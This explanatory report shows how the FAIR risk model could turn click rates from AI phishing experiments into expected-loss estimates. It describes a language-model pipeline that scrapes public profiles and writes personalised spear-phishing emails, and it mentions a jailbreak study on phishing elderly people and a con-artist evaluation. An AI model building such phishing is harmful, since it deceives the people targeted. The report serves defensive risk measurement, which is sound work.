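# Can the FAIR Cyber-Risk Model Turn AI Phishing Demonstrations into Expected-Loss Estimates?

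## How FAIR breaks a cyber risk into frequency and loss

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a model for expressing a cyber risk in money. An analyst estimates how often a particular kind of loss will happen and how much each occurrence will cost, then combines the two into a forecast of losses over some period, usually a year. Companies use these forecasts to decide which risks to accept and how much to spend on reducing the others.

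Phishing is a common subject for this kind of analysis. A phishing message pretends to come from someone the reader trusts, such as a supplier or colleague, to obtain a password or payment. Researchers and AI developers have tested phishing messages written by language models, and they usually report the click rate, the share of recipients who clicked the link. Converting a click rate into an expected loss in money takes several more numbers, and FAIR is useful here mainly because it defines each of them.

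### Where the model comes from

Jack Jones devised FAIR in the early 2000s (Todd Tucker, *Expanding the FAIR Vision*), when he was chief information security officer at Nationwide, an American insurer (InsuranceNewsNet, *FAIR Institute Formed to Help Manage Information Security and Operational Risk*). People in his field did not agree on what their basic words meant. The same software flaw could appear as a "threat" in one reference work, a "risk" in another and a "vulnerability" in a third. In 2008 a company called Risk Management Insight contributed the model to The Open Group, a consortium that publishes technology standards, as the starting point for a common vocabulary (Security Today, *Open Group Seeks Universal Risk Management Taxonomy*, 2008).

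The Open Group publishes FAIR as two standards, together called Open FAIR. Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), first published in January 2009, defines the factors and how they relate. Risk Analysis (O-RA), first published in October 2013, sets out the procedure. According to John Linford's *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2*, the two documents had accumulated discrepancies and a good deal of repetition before a joint revision produced O-RT 3.0 and O-RA 2.0. Editions 3.0.1 and 2.0.1 date from November 2021. *Exciting Updates for the Open FAIR Body of Knowledge and Certification Program* (Linford and Brouch, 2025) announced O-RT 3.1 and O-RA 2.1 in May 2025. The changes concern a new governance function in a US government cybersecurity framework, plus small edits for consistency, so the 2021 definitions should still hold.

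The FAIR Institute, whose standards committee Jones chairs, also publishes the model, and issued its own version 3.0 in January 2025. Tucker calls the two versions "materially identical" apart from one word. The Open Group calls the chance that an attack succeeds "vulnerability", but the Institute prefers "susceptibility" because security staff generally use "vulnerability" for a flaw in software. The Open Group accepts "susceptibility" as a synonym, and it is the clearer word. The Institute has since been adding standards around the model without changing the model itself. One of them, presented in FAIR Institute's *Announcing the FAIR Cyber Risk Management Program (FAIR-CRMP) Standard v1.0*, covers running a whole risk programme.

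### The loss scenario comes first

A FAIR analysis starts with what The Open Group calls a loss scenario, which has to name who bears the loss, which asset is affected, who attacks, what the attacker does and what loss event follows. *A FAIR Taxonomy for Cyber Risk Scenarios* (Goyal, Scott and Tucker, 2025) compresses this into a sentence with four blanks, for the threat, the asset, the method and the effect. It gives "Phishing is a big risk to our organization" as one example of a bad risk statement, and replaces it with a scenario in which cybercriminals target company funds by taking over a business email account through phishing, causing a direct financial loss.

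The later numbers mean little without this scenario. The Open Group compares susceptibility to the strength of a rope, whose rating helps predict whether it will hold a weight but not whether it will survive a fire. Likewise, an analyst can't use a 5% chance that a fake invoice succeeds to estimate the risk from stolen laptops.

The scenario also defines what counts as one threat event. Twenty fraudulent emails that arrive in four bursts of five could be counted as twenty events or as four. Either count works if the susceptibility refers to the same unit. Suppose each email has a 5% chance of success, independently of the others. A burst of five then has a 23% chance of at least one success, and an analyst who multiplied twenty emails by 23% would overstate the frequency of loss more than fourfold. For phishing, the convenient unit is one message delivered to one employee's inbox.

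Scenarios should also be narrow. In O-RA, The Open Group advises separate analyses where attackers differ widely in capability, use different routes or strike at very different rates. It would even separate the theft of a laptop from the loss of the data on it. By that rule, generic phishing, which sends everyone the same message, and spear phishing, which tailors each message to its recipient, will often need separate scenarios. Each analysis counts only the losses of one party, the "primary stakeholder". When that party is a company, harm to a customer counts only to the extent that it causes the company a loss, for instance through a lawsuit.

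### The factors and the formulas

FAIR defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". Frequency and magnitude are the two main branches of a tree, and each divides further.

| Factor | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Contact frequency | How often attackers come into contact with the asset | Events per year |
| Probability of action | Chance that an attacker in contact goes on to act against the asset | 0 to 100% |
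| Threat event frequency | How often attackers act, successfully or not | Events per year |
| Susceptibility | Chance that a threat event becomes a loss event | 0 to 100% |
| Loss event frequency | How often attackers succeed in causing a loss | Events per year |
| Primary loss | Cost that follows directly from the event | Money |
| Secondary loss event frequency | Chance that a primary loss leads to a secondary one | 0 to 100% |
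| Secondary loss | Further cost from the reactions of customers, regulators and other outsiders | Money |

The frequency branch follows an attack in order, starting with contact. According to the FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025), a criminal is in contact with a web application if he knows it exists and has unimpeded access to it over the network. He may still decide that attacking it is not worth the effort or the danger, whereas a tornado that reaches a house always acts on it. If he does attack, a threat event has occurred, but an attack that gets nowhere is not a loss event.

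Hence the first two formulas:

threat event frequency = contact frequency × probability of action

loss event frequency = threat event frequency × susceptibility

In O-RA, The Open Group defines susceptibility as the probability of a loss event given a threat event, and adds that loss events cannot outnumber threat events, nor threat events outnumber contacts. The products follow directly, although O-RA does not print them in this form. If attackers make contact forty times a year and act half the time, the expected number of threat events is twenty a year. When the inputs are uncertain, their averages multiply like this only if the factors vary independently, which the standard assumes. According to The Open Group's *Open FAIR*, a separate mathematics guide from September 2022 translates the concepts into probability models.

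An analyst with good records can estimate susceptibility by dividing the number of past loss events by the number of past threat events. Otherwise, the analyst can place the attackers' capability and the strength of the defences on a percentile scale and estimate how often capability exceeds strength.

On the magnitude side, The Open Group illustrates primary and secondary loss with a payment processor that suffers a breach. The cost of responding and recovering is primary. If criminals then defraud the processor's customers and those customers sue, the cost of the lawsuit is secondary. Both kinds can include any of six forms of loss, from lost productivity to damaged reputation. A secondary loss cannot happen without a primary one, and often it does not happen at all, which is why its "frequency" is really a probability despite the name. O-RA gives total loss magnitude as primary plus secondary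 loss. That sum describes a single event in which both occur. For an average over many events the secondary part needs weighting by its chance:

expected annual loss = loss event frequency × (mean primary loss + chance of secondary loss × mean secondary loss)

### A small example

Suppose, using invented round figures, that a firm receives 20 phishing messages a year asking it to pay a false invoice. Each message has a 5% chance of causing a loss, so the firm should expect 20 × 0.05 = 1 loss event a year. Each event costs $80,000 directly, and one time in ten the reaction of a business partner or regulator costs the firm another $500,000. The average cost of an event is therefore $80,000 + 0.10 × $500,000 = $130,000, which is also the expected annual loss at one event a year. O-RA's rule on significant digits allows a product no more of them than its least precise input has, so the firm should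 report "about $100,000". The example keeps $130,000 because it makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

When loss events average one a year, some years have none and others have more than one. The Poisson distribution describes how many events occur in a period when they arrive independently at a steady average rate. ASTM's *A Primer on the Poisson Distribution and Applications in Quality Control* describes it as a common choice for rare events in risk analysis. If the loss events follow this distribution, the chance of a year with no event is e⁻¹, or 37%, the chance of at least one is 63%, and the chance of two or more is 26%.

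Analysts can easily confuse rates with probabilities because both publishers let them state a frequency as either one. The FAIR Institute equates one event in 20 years with a 5% chance in the next twelve months. For an event that rare, the shortcut is close to the Poisson answer of 4.9%. At an average of one event a year, it would give a probability of 100% instead of 63%.

### From ranges to a distribution of losses

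No real firm knows those five inputs exactly. In O-RA, The Open Group therefore has the analyst enter each uncertain factor as a range, with a minimum, a maximum and a most likely value. The analyst should be 90% confident that the range contains the true value, with a 5% chance that it lies below the minimum and a 5% chance that it lies above the maximum.

The analyst then chooses a distribution, which sets how likely each value in the range is. A uniform distribution suits a factor when the analyst knows only its minimum and maximum. A log-normal distribution suits losses, because most are small and a few are enormous, and a Poisson distribution may suit the number of threat events. FAIR does not require any of these. The FAIR Institute says it is also a misperception that FAIR requires the PERT distribution, a curve from project planning.

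Multiplying ranges by hand is awkward, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. To simulate one year of the example, a computer draws a threat event frequency and a susceptibility, each from its own distribution, and multiplies them. It then draws the number of loss events from a Poisson distribution with that product as its mean. For each event, it draws a primary loss, uses the estimated chance of a secondary loss to determine at random whether one follows, and if so draws its size. The sum of these losses is the loss for that year. Several thousand simulated years give the analyst a distribution of annual losses, and its mean is the expected annual loss.

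Even with all five inputs held fixed, the loss in a single year can differ greatly from the mean. In the example, 37% of years cost nothing and 33% cost exactly $80,000. Another 21% have two or more events but no secondary loss, and cost $160,000 or more. The remaining 9.5% have at least one secondary loss and cost $580,000 or more. No year costs exactly the mean of $130,000. The mean is the right figure for setting aside money over many years or comparing one risk with another, but it describes a single year badly, so O-RA also suggests reporting the loss that the firm would exceed in, say, one year out of ten.

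The choice of distribution matters most for the size of losses. Suppose an analyst is 90% confident that an event would cost between $10,000 and $1 million, and chooses a log-normal distribution. The most likely value is then about $14,000, the median is $100,000 and the mean is about $266,000. An analyst who multiplied the most likely values together would miss nearly all of the expected loss.

In O-RA, the Open Group describes the distribution as bounded by the analyst's range, but by its own convention one outcome in ten falls outside that range. If a tool treats the two ends of the range as hard limits, the mean in this example falls by a third, from about $266,000 to about $176,000. Because a software setting can change the expected loss this much, it is worth checking how a tool treats the maximum before relying on its output.

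### Choosing a level of the tree

The Open Group and the Institute both let analysts estimate at any level of the tree without filling in the levels below. In the example, a firm with good records of invoice fraud could skip the 20 messages and the 5% and enter one loss event a year. O-RA recommends starting as high in the tree as the data allow. Lower factors are often more abstract and harder to estimate, and splitting a number into two guesses does not improve it.

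O-RA gives several reasons for estimating at a lower level. The firm may have no past losses to count, or better data on attempts than on losses. It may want to compare defences that work on one particular factor. Or something may have changed since the records began, which is the difficulty with AI-written phishing. A firm's loss history reflects the messages attackers were sending at the time. If language models now make phishing messages more persuasive, or cheaper to produce in quantity, the old loss event frequency is out of date, and the analyst has to examine the factors beneath it to see which has changed and by how much. An experiment on AI phishing can contribute only at that lower level, where the analyst also needs a number for every factor next to the one it informs.

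### Four grades of observability

The Open Group states that its documentation does not specify where analysts should get the information for those numbers, and the Institute also leaves the choice of data open. O-RA does require analysts to record the source of each estimate. For AI phishing, it also helps to ask who can observe the quantity at all. The four possible answers can serve as grades: own record, experiment, outside record and no record.

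Own record covers what the organisation itself writes down. O-RA uses the example of lost laptops, where a random employee can offer an opinion about how many go missing each year, but the department that manages them can produce a count. For phishing, this category usually includes the messages that reached inboxes and the payments that went to the wrong account.

Some quantities missing from the files can be measured by experiment, such as the share of employees who click on a test message. Demonstrations of AI phishing provide this grade of evidence. The results hold for the people and messages tested, but applying them to other people or to attacks by real criminals requires further argument.

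An outside record is data that someone outside the company holds. A mail provider can count the messages it rejected before they reached the company. An AI developer may be able to see what an account asked its model to write, and the police hold reports from other victims. The company might obtain a published total, a sample, or nothing. A change in disclosure could improve estimates of these quantities without any new research.

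The last grade means that no record exists. For example, a criminal who finds a company's staff list, considers it and picks another target may not appear in anyone's logs. That contact still counts in the denominator of probability of action, which is the share of contacts that lead to an attack.

Each grade applies to a particular quantity in a particular scenario, so one factor can involve several grades. A good grade does not guarantee an accurate number, since a company's own logs can be wrong.

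In O-RT, The Open Group classes an undetected intrusion as a threat event that becomes a loss event only on detection. An intruder could read a company's invoices for months without the company having suffered a loss event in FAIR's terms. This is reasonable as accounting, because nobody can put a price on a loss that nobody has seen. However, a susceptibility estimate based on the company's own history leaves out every undetected success, so the company will look safer when attackers are better at staying hidden.

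## What an AI phishing demonstration measures

In a typical demonstration, researchers choose a group of people, have a language model write each of them a phishing message, send the messages and count the clicks. The click rate they report is a conditional probability:

click rate = P(recipient clicks | a researcher chose this recipient, decided to attack and got the message delivered)

The conditions after the bar take as given most of what FAIR's frequency branch estimates. Contact has already happened, and the probability of action is 100% because the researchers decided to attack before they began. An experiment at a university could produce the same click rate whether criminals sent its staff ten phishing messages a year or a million.

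An AI phishing demonstration measures only how people respond to a delivered message, and each delivered message is one threat event. A click is not yet a loss, so the click rate is at most one part of susceptibility.

### A field test on 7,741 university staff

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested the employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, including researchers, administrators, technicians and working students. They presented their paper, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

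The researchers collected staff addresses from public web pages and guessed others from common names, as an outside attacker could. Web searches found public information on 4,010 of the 7,741 people. The other 3,731 had no public profile, so they all received generic messages.

Most people with a profile received a spear phishing message written by a chain of language models. A program first downloaded the top five search results for the person's address. One model extracted the information about that person, and another condensed it into a profile. A third chose a plausible sender from a list of invented academic contacts, and a specially trained copy of that third model wrote the email, typically a conference invitation or a proposal to collaborate. All the models ran on the researchers' own hardware, at about three cents per message. The largest was small by current standards, with 14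 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

For comparison, a senior researcher with phishing experience wrote individual messages to 100 randomly chosen people with profiles, using the same invented senders. The researcher had five minutes to look up each person and two minutes to write each message. The team also used two generic messages. One was a password-reset notice for the university's file-sharing service, adapted from the university's own phishing training. The other was an invitation to a staff survey, which the team picked from three candidates written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

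Each person received one message. Anyone who clicked landed on a page that explained the exercise, and the team recorded the click anonymously. Nobody could enter a password or make a payment, so the experiment did not measure anything after the click.

| Message | Recipients | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Share of sent | Share of delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM spear phishing | With profile | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
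| Human spear phishing | With profile | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Generic, LLM | With profile | 300 | 264 | 18 | 6.0% | 6.8% |
| Generic, LLM | Without profile | 1,865 | 1,471 | 47 | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Generic, human | With profile | 300 | 283 | 14 | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Generic, human | Without profile | 1,866 | 1,635 | 65 | 3.5% | 4.0% |

Czybik and colleagues summarise these results as click rates of 10.0% for LLM spear phishing, 24.2% for human spear phishing, 3.7% for the generic LLM message and 4.1% for the generic human one. They say they calculate click rates from delivered messages, and they do so for every figure except the 10.0%, which is 330 clicks divided by the 3,310 messages sent. Dividing by delivered messages gives 10.4%.

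The error matters little for the spear phishing messages, because 96% of them arrived. Only 80% of the LLM's generic messages did, so their click rate would fall from 3.7% of messages delivered to 3.0% of messages sent. A FAIR analysis that counts delivered messages as threat events should use the 10.4% click rate for spear phishing. Multiplying that rate by the number of messages sent would count some people who never received one.

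### The headline ratio

The study's best-known result is that personalisation multiplied the click rate by 2.74. The published counts reproduce this number only if the spear phishing total includes the 100 human-written messages. That total is 354 clicks on 3,276 delivered messages (10.8%), compared with 144 clicks on 3,653 generic ones (3.9%). For the LLM-written spear phishing messages alone, the ratio is 2.6.

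A bigger problem is that the two groups being compared contain different kinds of people. Everyone who received spear phishing had a public profile, whereas 85% of those who received a generic message had none. People with profiles may click more because they probably hear from strangers more often, and some of the addresses with no trace on the web may belong to accounts that nobody reads. The results for the survey invitation are consistent with this: 6.8% of people with profiles clicked, compared with 3.2% of the rest. The gap was much smaller for the password reset, at 4.9% against 4.0%.

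Czybik and colleagues foresaw the problem and built a check into the design. They divided the people with profiles into three subgroups by the length of the profile, then randomly picked 200 from each to receive generic messages, half of them the survey invitation and half the password reset. The detailed results in the paper's appendix list these 600 people separately. Because chance alone decided which of the people with profiles received a generic message, their clicks give a fair baseline for the LLM's spear phishing:

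- against the survey invitation, 10.4% ÷ 6.8% = 1.5
- against the password reset, 10.4% ÷ 4.9% = 2.1
- against both together, 10.4% ÷ 5.9% = 1.8

The baselines are based on only 18 and 14 clicks, so the ratios are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.96 to 2.4 for the survey invitation, 1.2 to 3.5 for the password reset and 1.2 to 2.5 for the two together. Personalisation very likely increased clicks at Braunschweig, but the paper's abstract overstates the effect on comparable people with the phrase "almost triples". A factor somewhat below two is a better central estimate.

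Within that average, the effect of personalisation varied with the length of the recipient's profile. Among people with short or medium profiles, 12.4% clicked on the LLM's spear phishing, about twice the 6.0% who clicked on a generic message. Among people with the longest profiles, the figures were 6.3% and 5.5%, so personalisation made little difference. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had more material, they paraphrased more and their emails were less faithful to the facts about the person. The researchers also suggest that people with a large public presence may be more aware of phishing or handle their email differently. Both explanations could be true, and the ten clicks on generic messages in this subgroup are too few to distinguish between them.

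Another weakness is that the generic side consists of just two texts. In 2024 the university ran two training campaigns with other password-reset messages, which had response rates of 5.3% among academic staff and 7.0% among everyone else. Against a baseline of 7.0%, the LLM's 10.4% would be a ratio of 1.5. The earlier campaigns reached different groups at a different time, so this comparison can't replace the randomised one, but it shows how much a baseline can vary.

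### How the test conditions affect the result

Czybik and colleagues regard their click rates as a lower bound on what real attackers could achieve. This seems reasonable for delivered messages. A week before the first phishing email, every participant received a notice about the training, with links to lessons on spotting phishing and instructions to delete suspicious messages and not click their links. The researchers cite a field experiment by Baillon and colleagues in which people without such a warning clicked more. Braunschweig also trains its staff regularly. In a test on a few consenting people, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the small local models did.

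The whitelist has the opposite effect. The university exempted the researchers' server from its spam filter, so the filter could not block any of their messages. This hardly affects the share of delivered messages that people click, but a real campaign would first have to get past the filter, which bears on threat event frequency.

Even if the click rates are lower bounds, the ratio between them need not be. The password-reset message closely resembled the ones in earlier training. If the training and the warning protected staff better against this familiar message than against an unfamiliar conference invitation, they raised the ratio of spear-phishing to generic clicks. In an organisation without training, both click rates might then be higher and the ratio smaller. Everyone at Braunschweig received the warning, so the data cannot show whether this is the case.

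It is harder to accept the paper's description of the human-written messages as an upper bound on what more advanced models could achieve. A single researcher spent seven minutes on each target, and nothing suggests that this is the best anyone could do. The click rate is also uncertain, since 24 clicks on 99 messages are compatible with a true rate from 17% to 34%.

### From a ratio to an uplift

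To measure what AI adds, an analyst needs the uplift, which is the click rate when attackers use AI divided by the click rate when they do not. In the Braunschweig data, the uplift is very different depending on what the attackers would have sent without AI.

If attackers would otherwise have sent the password reset, switching to LLM spear phishing raises the click rate by a factor of 2.1. If they would otherwise have researched and written each message by hand, the switch cuts the click rate to 0.43 of its former level. If they keep sending one generic message to everyone but let a model write it, the effect is unclear, because the LLM's generic message did somewhat better than the human one among people with profiles and somewhat worse among the others. The ratio of 1.5 against the survey invitation measures the effect of personalisation rather than uplift from AI, because language models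 wrote the messages on both sides of that comparison.

AI may make spear phishing more dangerous even at an uplift of 0.43. The researcher took almost twelve hours to write 100 messages manually, and an attacker who can send thousands of personalized messages with the same effort may get far more clicks despite the lower click rate. That gain belongs in the number of threat events, and an analyst who also adds it to the click rate would count it twice.

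### Why another experiment found 54%

People also cite a much higher figure than the one from Braunschweig. *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues) reported that 54% of recipients clicked on fully automated AI messages. The journal version came out in February 2026, but the models date from 2024.

The team recruited 101 people through flyers around university campuses and messages to university mailing lists, and offered each a $5 gift card or donation. Volunteers gave their affiliation and field of study or work. On the sign-up form, the team told them to expect "targeted marketing emails" but did not mention phishing or click tracking. The team then used a spreadsheet to assign them at random to four groups of about 25.

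- The control group received a lightly edited piece of real spam about a research workshop. Three of 26 people clicked, or 12%.
- The human expert group received one email, the same for everyone, in which a supposed researcher at a top university offered places on a project. The team wrote it by following published guidelines on persuasion. Thirteen of 24 clicked, or 54%.
- For the AI group, an agent running on GPT-4o searched the web for each person, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a personal email from the results. Fourteen of 26 clicked, or 54%.
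- The last group received AI messages that two of the researchers had checked and could correct. They edited the text of about half, mostly by changing a few words. Fourteen of 25 clicked, or 56%.

The difference in click rates between the AI and control groups is too large to be chance, but its size is uncertain because the control group had only three clicks. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 1.5 to 14. The claim that AI performed on par with human experts is weaker than it sounds, because with groups this small the true difference could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction.

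A formatting mistake makes the expert figure even less reliable. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link accidentally extended over the rest of the text. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked (73%), compared with five of the 13 who received the email as intended (38%). Heiding and colleagues note that the difference may be noise. If it is real, the AI emails matched an expert click rate that the mistake had raised.

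No IT department whitelisted these messages, but the researchers dropped or reworded control emails that filters blocked during piloting, because they wanted to measure people's reactions rather than filter performance. The result therefore applies to messages that get past the filters, as it did at Braunschweig.

The 54% and the 10% can both be right because the studies tested different attacks on people in different situations. Heiding's volunteers had recently agreed to receive tailored emails from a research project, so a phishing message about their own field could easily pass for one of those emails. Braunschweig's staff had not volunteered, and their employer had just warned them about phishing. Heiding and colleagues used two of the strongest models then available. Their agent kept searching until it had enough material, and could use each volunteer's stated field to confirm that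 it had found the right person. The team judged 88% of the resulting profiles accurate and sufficient. The Braunschweig system used only five search results and much weaker models.

The click rates on the generic messages suggest how much of the gap comes from the people and their situation. About 12% of Heiding's volunteers clicked on the control email, twice the 5.9% among Braunschweig staff with profiles. If this difference reflects a general readiness to click, it explains a factor of two in the fivefold difference between 54% and 10%. Better models, better information and luck would have to explain the rest. This split is only a rough estimate because the control group had so few clicks and the two experiments used different generic messages.

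Braunschweig is the better starting point for a company that wants to predict how its own staff would respond. The test covered employees as an attacker would find them, and the sampling error on the 10.4% is only about one percentage point either way. The larger uncertainty is how much the rate would differ in other workplaces, where staff may have had no warning and attackers may have better models. The rate there is more likely to be higher than lower, so a cautious analyst would use a range that extends well above 10%. The 54% is hard to justify as a typical value for employees.

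Other experiments confirm that the setting matters a great deal. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that 11% of 108 senior volunteers fell for AI-written phishing emails. According to the literature review by Czybik and colleagues, Weinz and colleagues studied generic phishing in several organisations and found click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies.

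Comparisons over time face the same problem. Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, offered Starbucks gift cards to 112 recruits and reported click rates as ranges: 30–44% for emails by GPT-4, 69–79% for emails that people wrote by expert rules, and 19–28% for ordinary phishing. The rise from 30–44% to 54% may not reflect progress in AI, because the rates for experts and for ordinary phishing both fell between the two experiments, so the emails or the volunteers must have differed. It is more reliable to compare the AI with the human experts in each experiment. GPT-4 was well behind them in 2023, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was roughly level with them a year later.

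People who cite a figure from an experiment often leave out these conditions. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on AI phishing, cite industry reports that "AI-enabled phishing operations" reached click rates of up to 54%, against roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. Both figures match those from the 101 volunteers. If they come from that experiment, click rates among people who had signed up for marketing emails are being cited as results of criminal campaigns.

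### Stated intentions

Some studies never deliver a message. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, recruited 180 working adults in the United States for an online survey and told them they would be judging simulated phishing emails. Participants entered their employer, job title, responsibilities, a coworker's first name and a shared project. GPT-4o then wrote eight emails for each person, using progressively more of these details. Participants rated how convincing each email was and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it.

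Participants said they would open the link 31.9% of the time when the email included only the employer's name, and 43.0% of the time when it included all the details. These percentages measure stated intentions, not clicks. The participants knew that every message was fake, had no inbox to deal with and could not choose to ignore an email. Francia and colleagues state that they did not design the study to estimate operational phishing success, so an analyst should keep the 43% out of a FAIR model.

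The comparison between levels of detail is more useful. In the statistical model, which compares responses within the same person, the estimated odds of choosing the link were 2.29 times as high with full details as with the employer's name alone. Odds are the chance of an event divided by the chance of its absence. The percentage choosing the link rose by a factor of only 1.35, so multiplying a click rate by 2.29 would considerably exaggerate the effect.

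The survey also helps explain the results for the long profiles at Braunschweig. Participants mentioned personal details mostly as a reason to trust an email, but a third of those mentions were negative, usually because a detail was wrong or vague. One person was asked for lesson plans but did not write them. In the survey, people supplied the facts about themselves, so the model had accurate material. An attacker who scrapes the web has to guess which facts are current and which belong to someone with a similar name. More information may therefore help only if it is accurate and the model uses it well. That would explain why intentions rose in the survey while the longest profiles had a low click rate.

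### What AI developers test

The published experiments use old models, and the prominent results in the documents that AI developers release with their newer models measure things other than click rates.

Cybersecurity evaluations in 2026 concentrate on software. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, which test whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 highlights the same two tests and others involving software such as the Firefox browser. These scores show that the models have become very capable of attacking computers, but they do not measure how many employees would click on a phishing email.

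In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model acts more safely than its predecessor when someone asks it to help commit fraud. This finding bears on whether criminals can get help from the model, which matters for the probability of action. It concerns the model's response to the request and involves no recipient who might be deceived.

An older OpenAI test, MakeMePay, came closer to measuring deception, though it still didn't involve people. According to Sherwood News, OpenAI had its o1 model play a con artist while another model played a target that had supposedly just received $100. The target handed over money about 25% of the time, and about 11% after OpenAI added safeguards. A language model playing a victim may be more or less gullible than a person, so neither percentage can substitute for a measure of human susceptibility.

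Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation and cybersecurity among the four areas of severe risk that the company tracks. Google's evaluations for harmful manipulation include human participants, according to a company representative quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind (2026) describes the risk as models changing people's beliefs and behaviour in direct interaction with them, and says it used such evaluations on Gemini 3 Pro. In a conversation, a model can respond to doubts and adjust its approach, whereas a phishing email usually has to succeed with a single message that appears to come from a colleague or supplier. A high manipulation score would be a reason to expect more persuasive phishing, but converting it into a click rate would require another experiment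 with real inboxes.

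## Susceptibility: where a click rate enters the model

A click rate can affect either susceptibility or threat event frequency in FAIR, depending on how the analyst defines the threat event. It is part of susceptibility when each delivered message counts as a threat event. An analyst could also define the threat event as a foothold, meaning the attacker controls an account or computer inside the company's network. The click then comes before the threat event and helps determine how often it happens.

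### Drawing the line

FAIR allows both choices. In The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1*, a threat event occurs when an attacker acts against an asset, so the point at which it begins depends on the asset in the loss scenario. An email asking a clerk to pay a false invoice is already an attempt on the company's money. An email that infects a receptionist's laptop is at most a first step towards the customer database, so an analyst could reasonably say the attack on the database starts later.

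In *FAIR Cyber Risk Analysis for AI Part 2*, a 2023 post for the FAIR Institute, Gust and Smilanich count a phishing email as a threat event only if someone clicks. In their scenario, an outside attacker uses phishing to get into a company's network and steals customers' personal data from its most sensitive database. They estimate threat event frequency from the number of phishing emails that reached inboxes and the click rate. Susceptibility then depends on the company's internal controls, such as intrusion detection, multi-factor authentication and network segmentation, which makes it harder for an intruder in one part of the network to reach the rest.

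The choice does not change the result. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that 1,000 phishing messages reach a company's inboxes each year, 1% of clicks eventually cause a loss, and AI raises the click rate from 4% to 10%.

| Where the click rate goes | Threat events per year before AI | Susceptibility before AI | Losses per year before AI | Losses per year with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
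| Susceptibility | 1,000 | 4% × 1% = 0.04% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Threat event frequency | 1,000 × 4% = 40 | 1% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Both (an error) | 1,000 × 4% = 40 | 4% × 1% = 0.04% | 0.016 | 0.1 | 6.25 |

Counting the click twice makes the loss event frequency 25 times too low before AI and ten times too low with AI, which overstates the uplift as 6.25 instead of 2.5. The mistake is easy to make when the inputs come from different people. For example, a security team may supply a count of "phishing incidents" that includes only messages somebody clicked, and the training department may then supply a click rate.

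An analyst can also count the same controls twice. Gust and Smilanich suggest taking the click rate from real clicks on malware that needed a clean-up, or from the company's own phishing tests. A test counts every click, whereas a clean-up happens only after the browser and the antivirus software have failed to stop the malware. The clean-up figure therefore already reflects those controls, and an analyst who uses it shouldn't reduce susceptibility for them again.

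Most experiments report clicks per message, so the earlier line is more convenient for using their results. With one delivered message as the threat event:

susceptibility = P(click | message delivered) × P(loss | click)

An AI phishing experiment measures the first factor.

### From the click to the loss

The steps behind the second factor depend on the scenario. To steal data, an attacker may need the employee to enter a password on a fake login page, then has to get past multi-factor authentication and move through the network to a system that holds valuable data. In business email compromise, the attacker may use the stolen mailbox to change the bank details on an invoice, and someone still has to approve the payment. Some payment fraud needs only a convincing request and a reply, so there is no link to click and a click rate doesn't apply.

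Multiplying the rates for each step is valid only if each rate describes the cases that got through the steps before it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticises some FAIR-style models for treating variables as independent or only weakly related, even though the later stages of a cyberattack can succeed only if the earlier ones did. For phishing, the practical danger is using a later rate measured on a different kind of click. A better-written message may attract careful people who click out of curiosity and then stop at the login page, so the number of stolen passwords would rise by less than the number of clicks. But a message that persuades a careful person to click may also persuade them to enter their password, and click counts alone cannot show which happens.

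*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a click is often not enough to compromise a system, because security tools check links and block automatic downloads. The attacker then needs a convincing website as well as a convincing email, but most research on phishing with language models has covered only the email.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) measured password submission as well as clicks, though its data are old. It analysed 192,840 simulated phishing messages delivered to 19,341 staff of a large research university between June 2016 and February 2020. Recipients clicked on 12.47% of the messages. In the campaigns where credential submission applied, they submitted credentials 2.99% of the time.

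The click rate covers all 17 campaigns and the credential rate only some of them, so the 24% obtained by dividing one by the other is not a reliable estimate of the share of people who clicked and then gave away a password. That share would be 50% if the click rate in the campaigns with credential data was 6%, and 15% if it was 20%. An analyst is better off using the 2.99% credential rate directly as the chance that a delivered message yields a password, which makes the click rate unnecessary. The 2.99% describes messages from before language models were in wide use, so it can only serve as a baseline.

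With multi-factor authentication, the attacker also needs a second proof of identity, such as a code from the employee's phone. A fake login page can ask for the code and pass it to the real site within seconds. A hardware security key that responds only to the genuine web address prevents this. The success rate at this step therefore depends heavily on which second factor the company uses, and an email experiment that ends at the click doesn't measure it.

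The same is true of movement inside the network and of payment checks. Czybik and colleagues recommend segmentation and multi-factor authentication, but give no success rate for either. A company can get closer to a rate by testing its own systems. *Analyst's Guide to Cyber Risk Data Sources* (Tucker, 2025) lists penetration tests as a source for susceptibility, and red-team exercises, in which specialists imitate a particular attacker, as a source for its components. For payments, the company could send its accounts department a fake change of bank details and see whether anyone phones the supplier to check.

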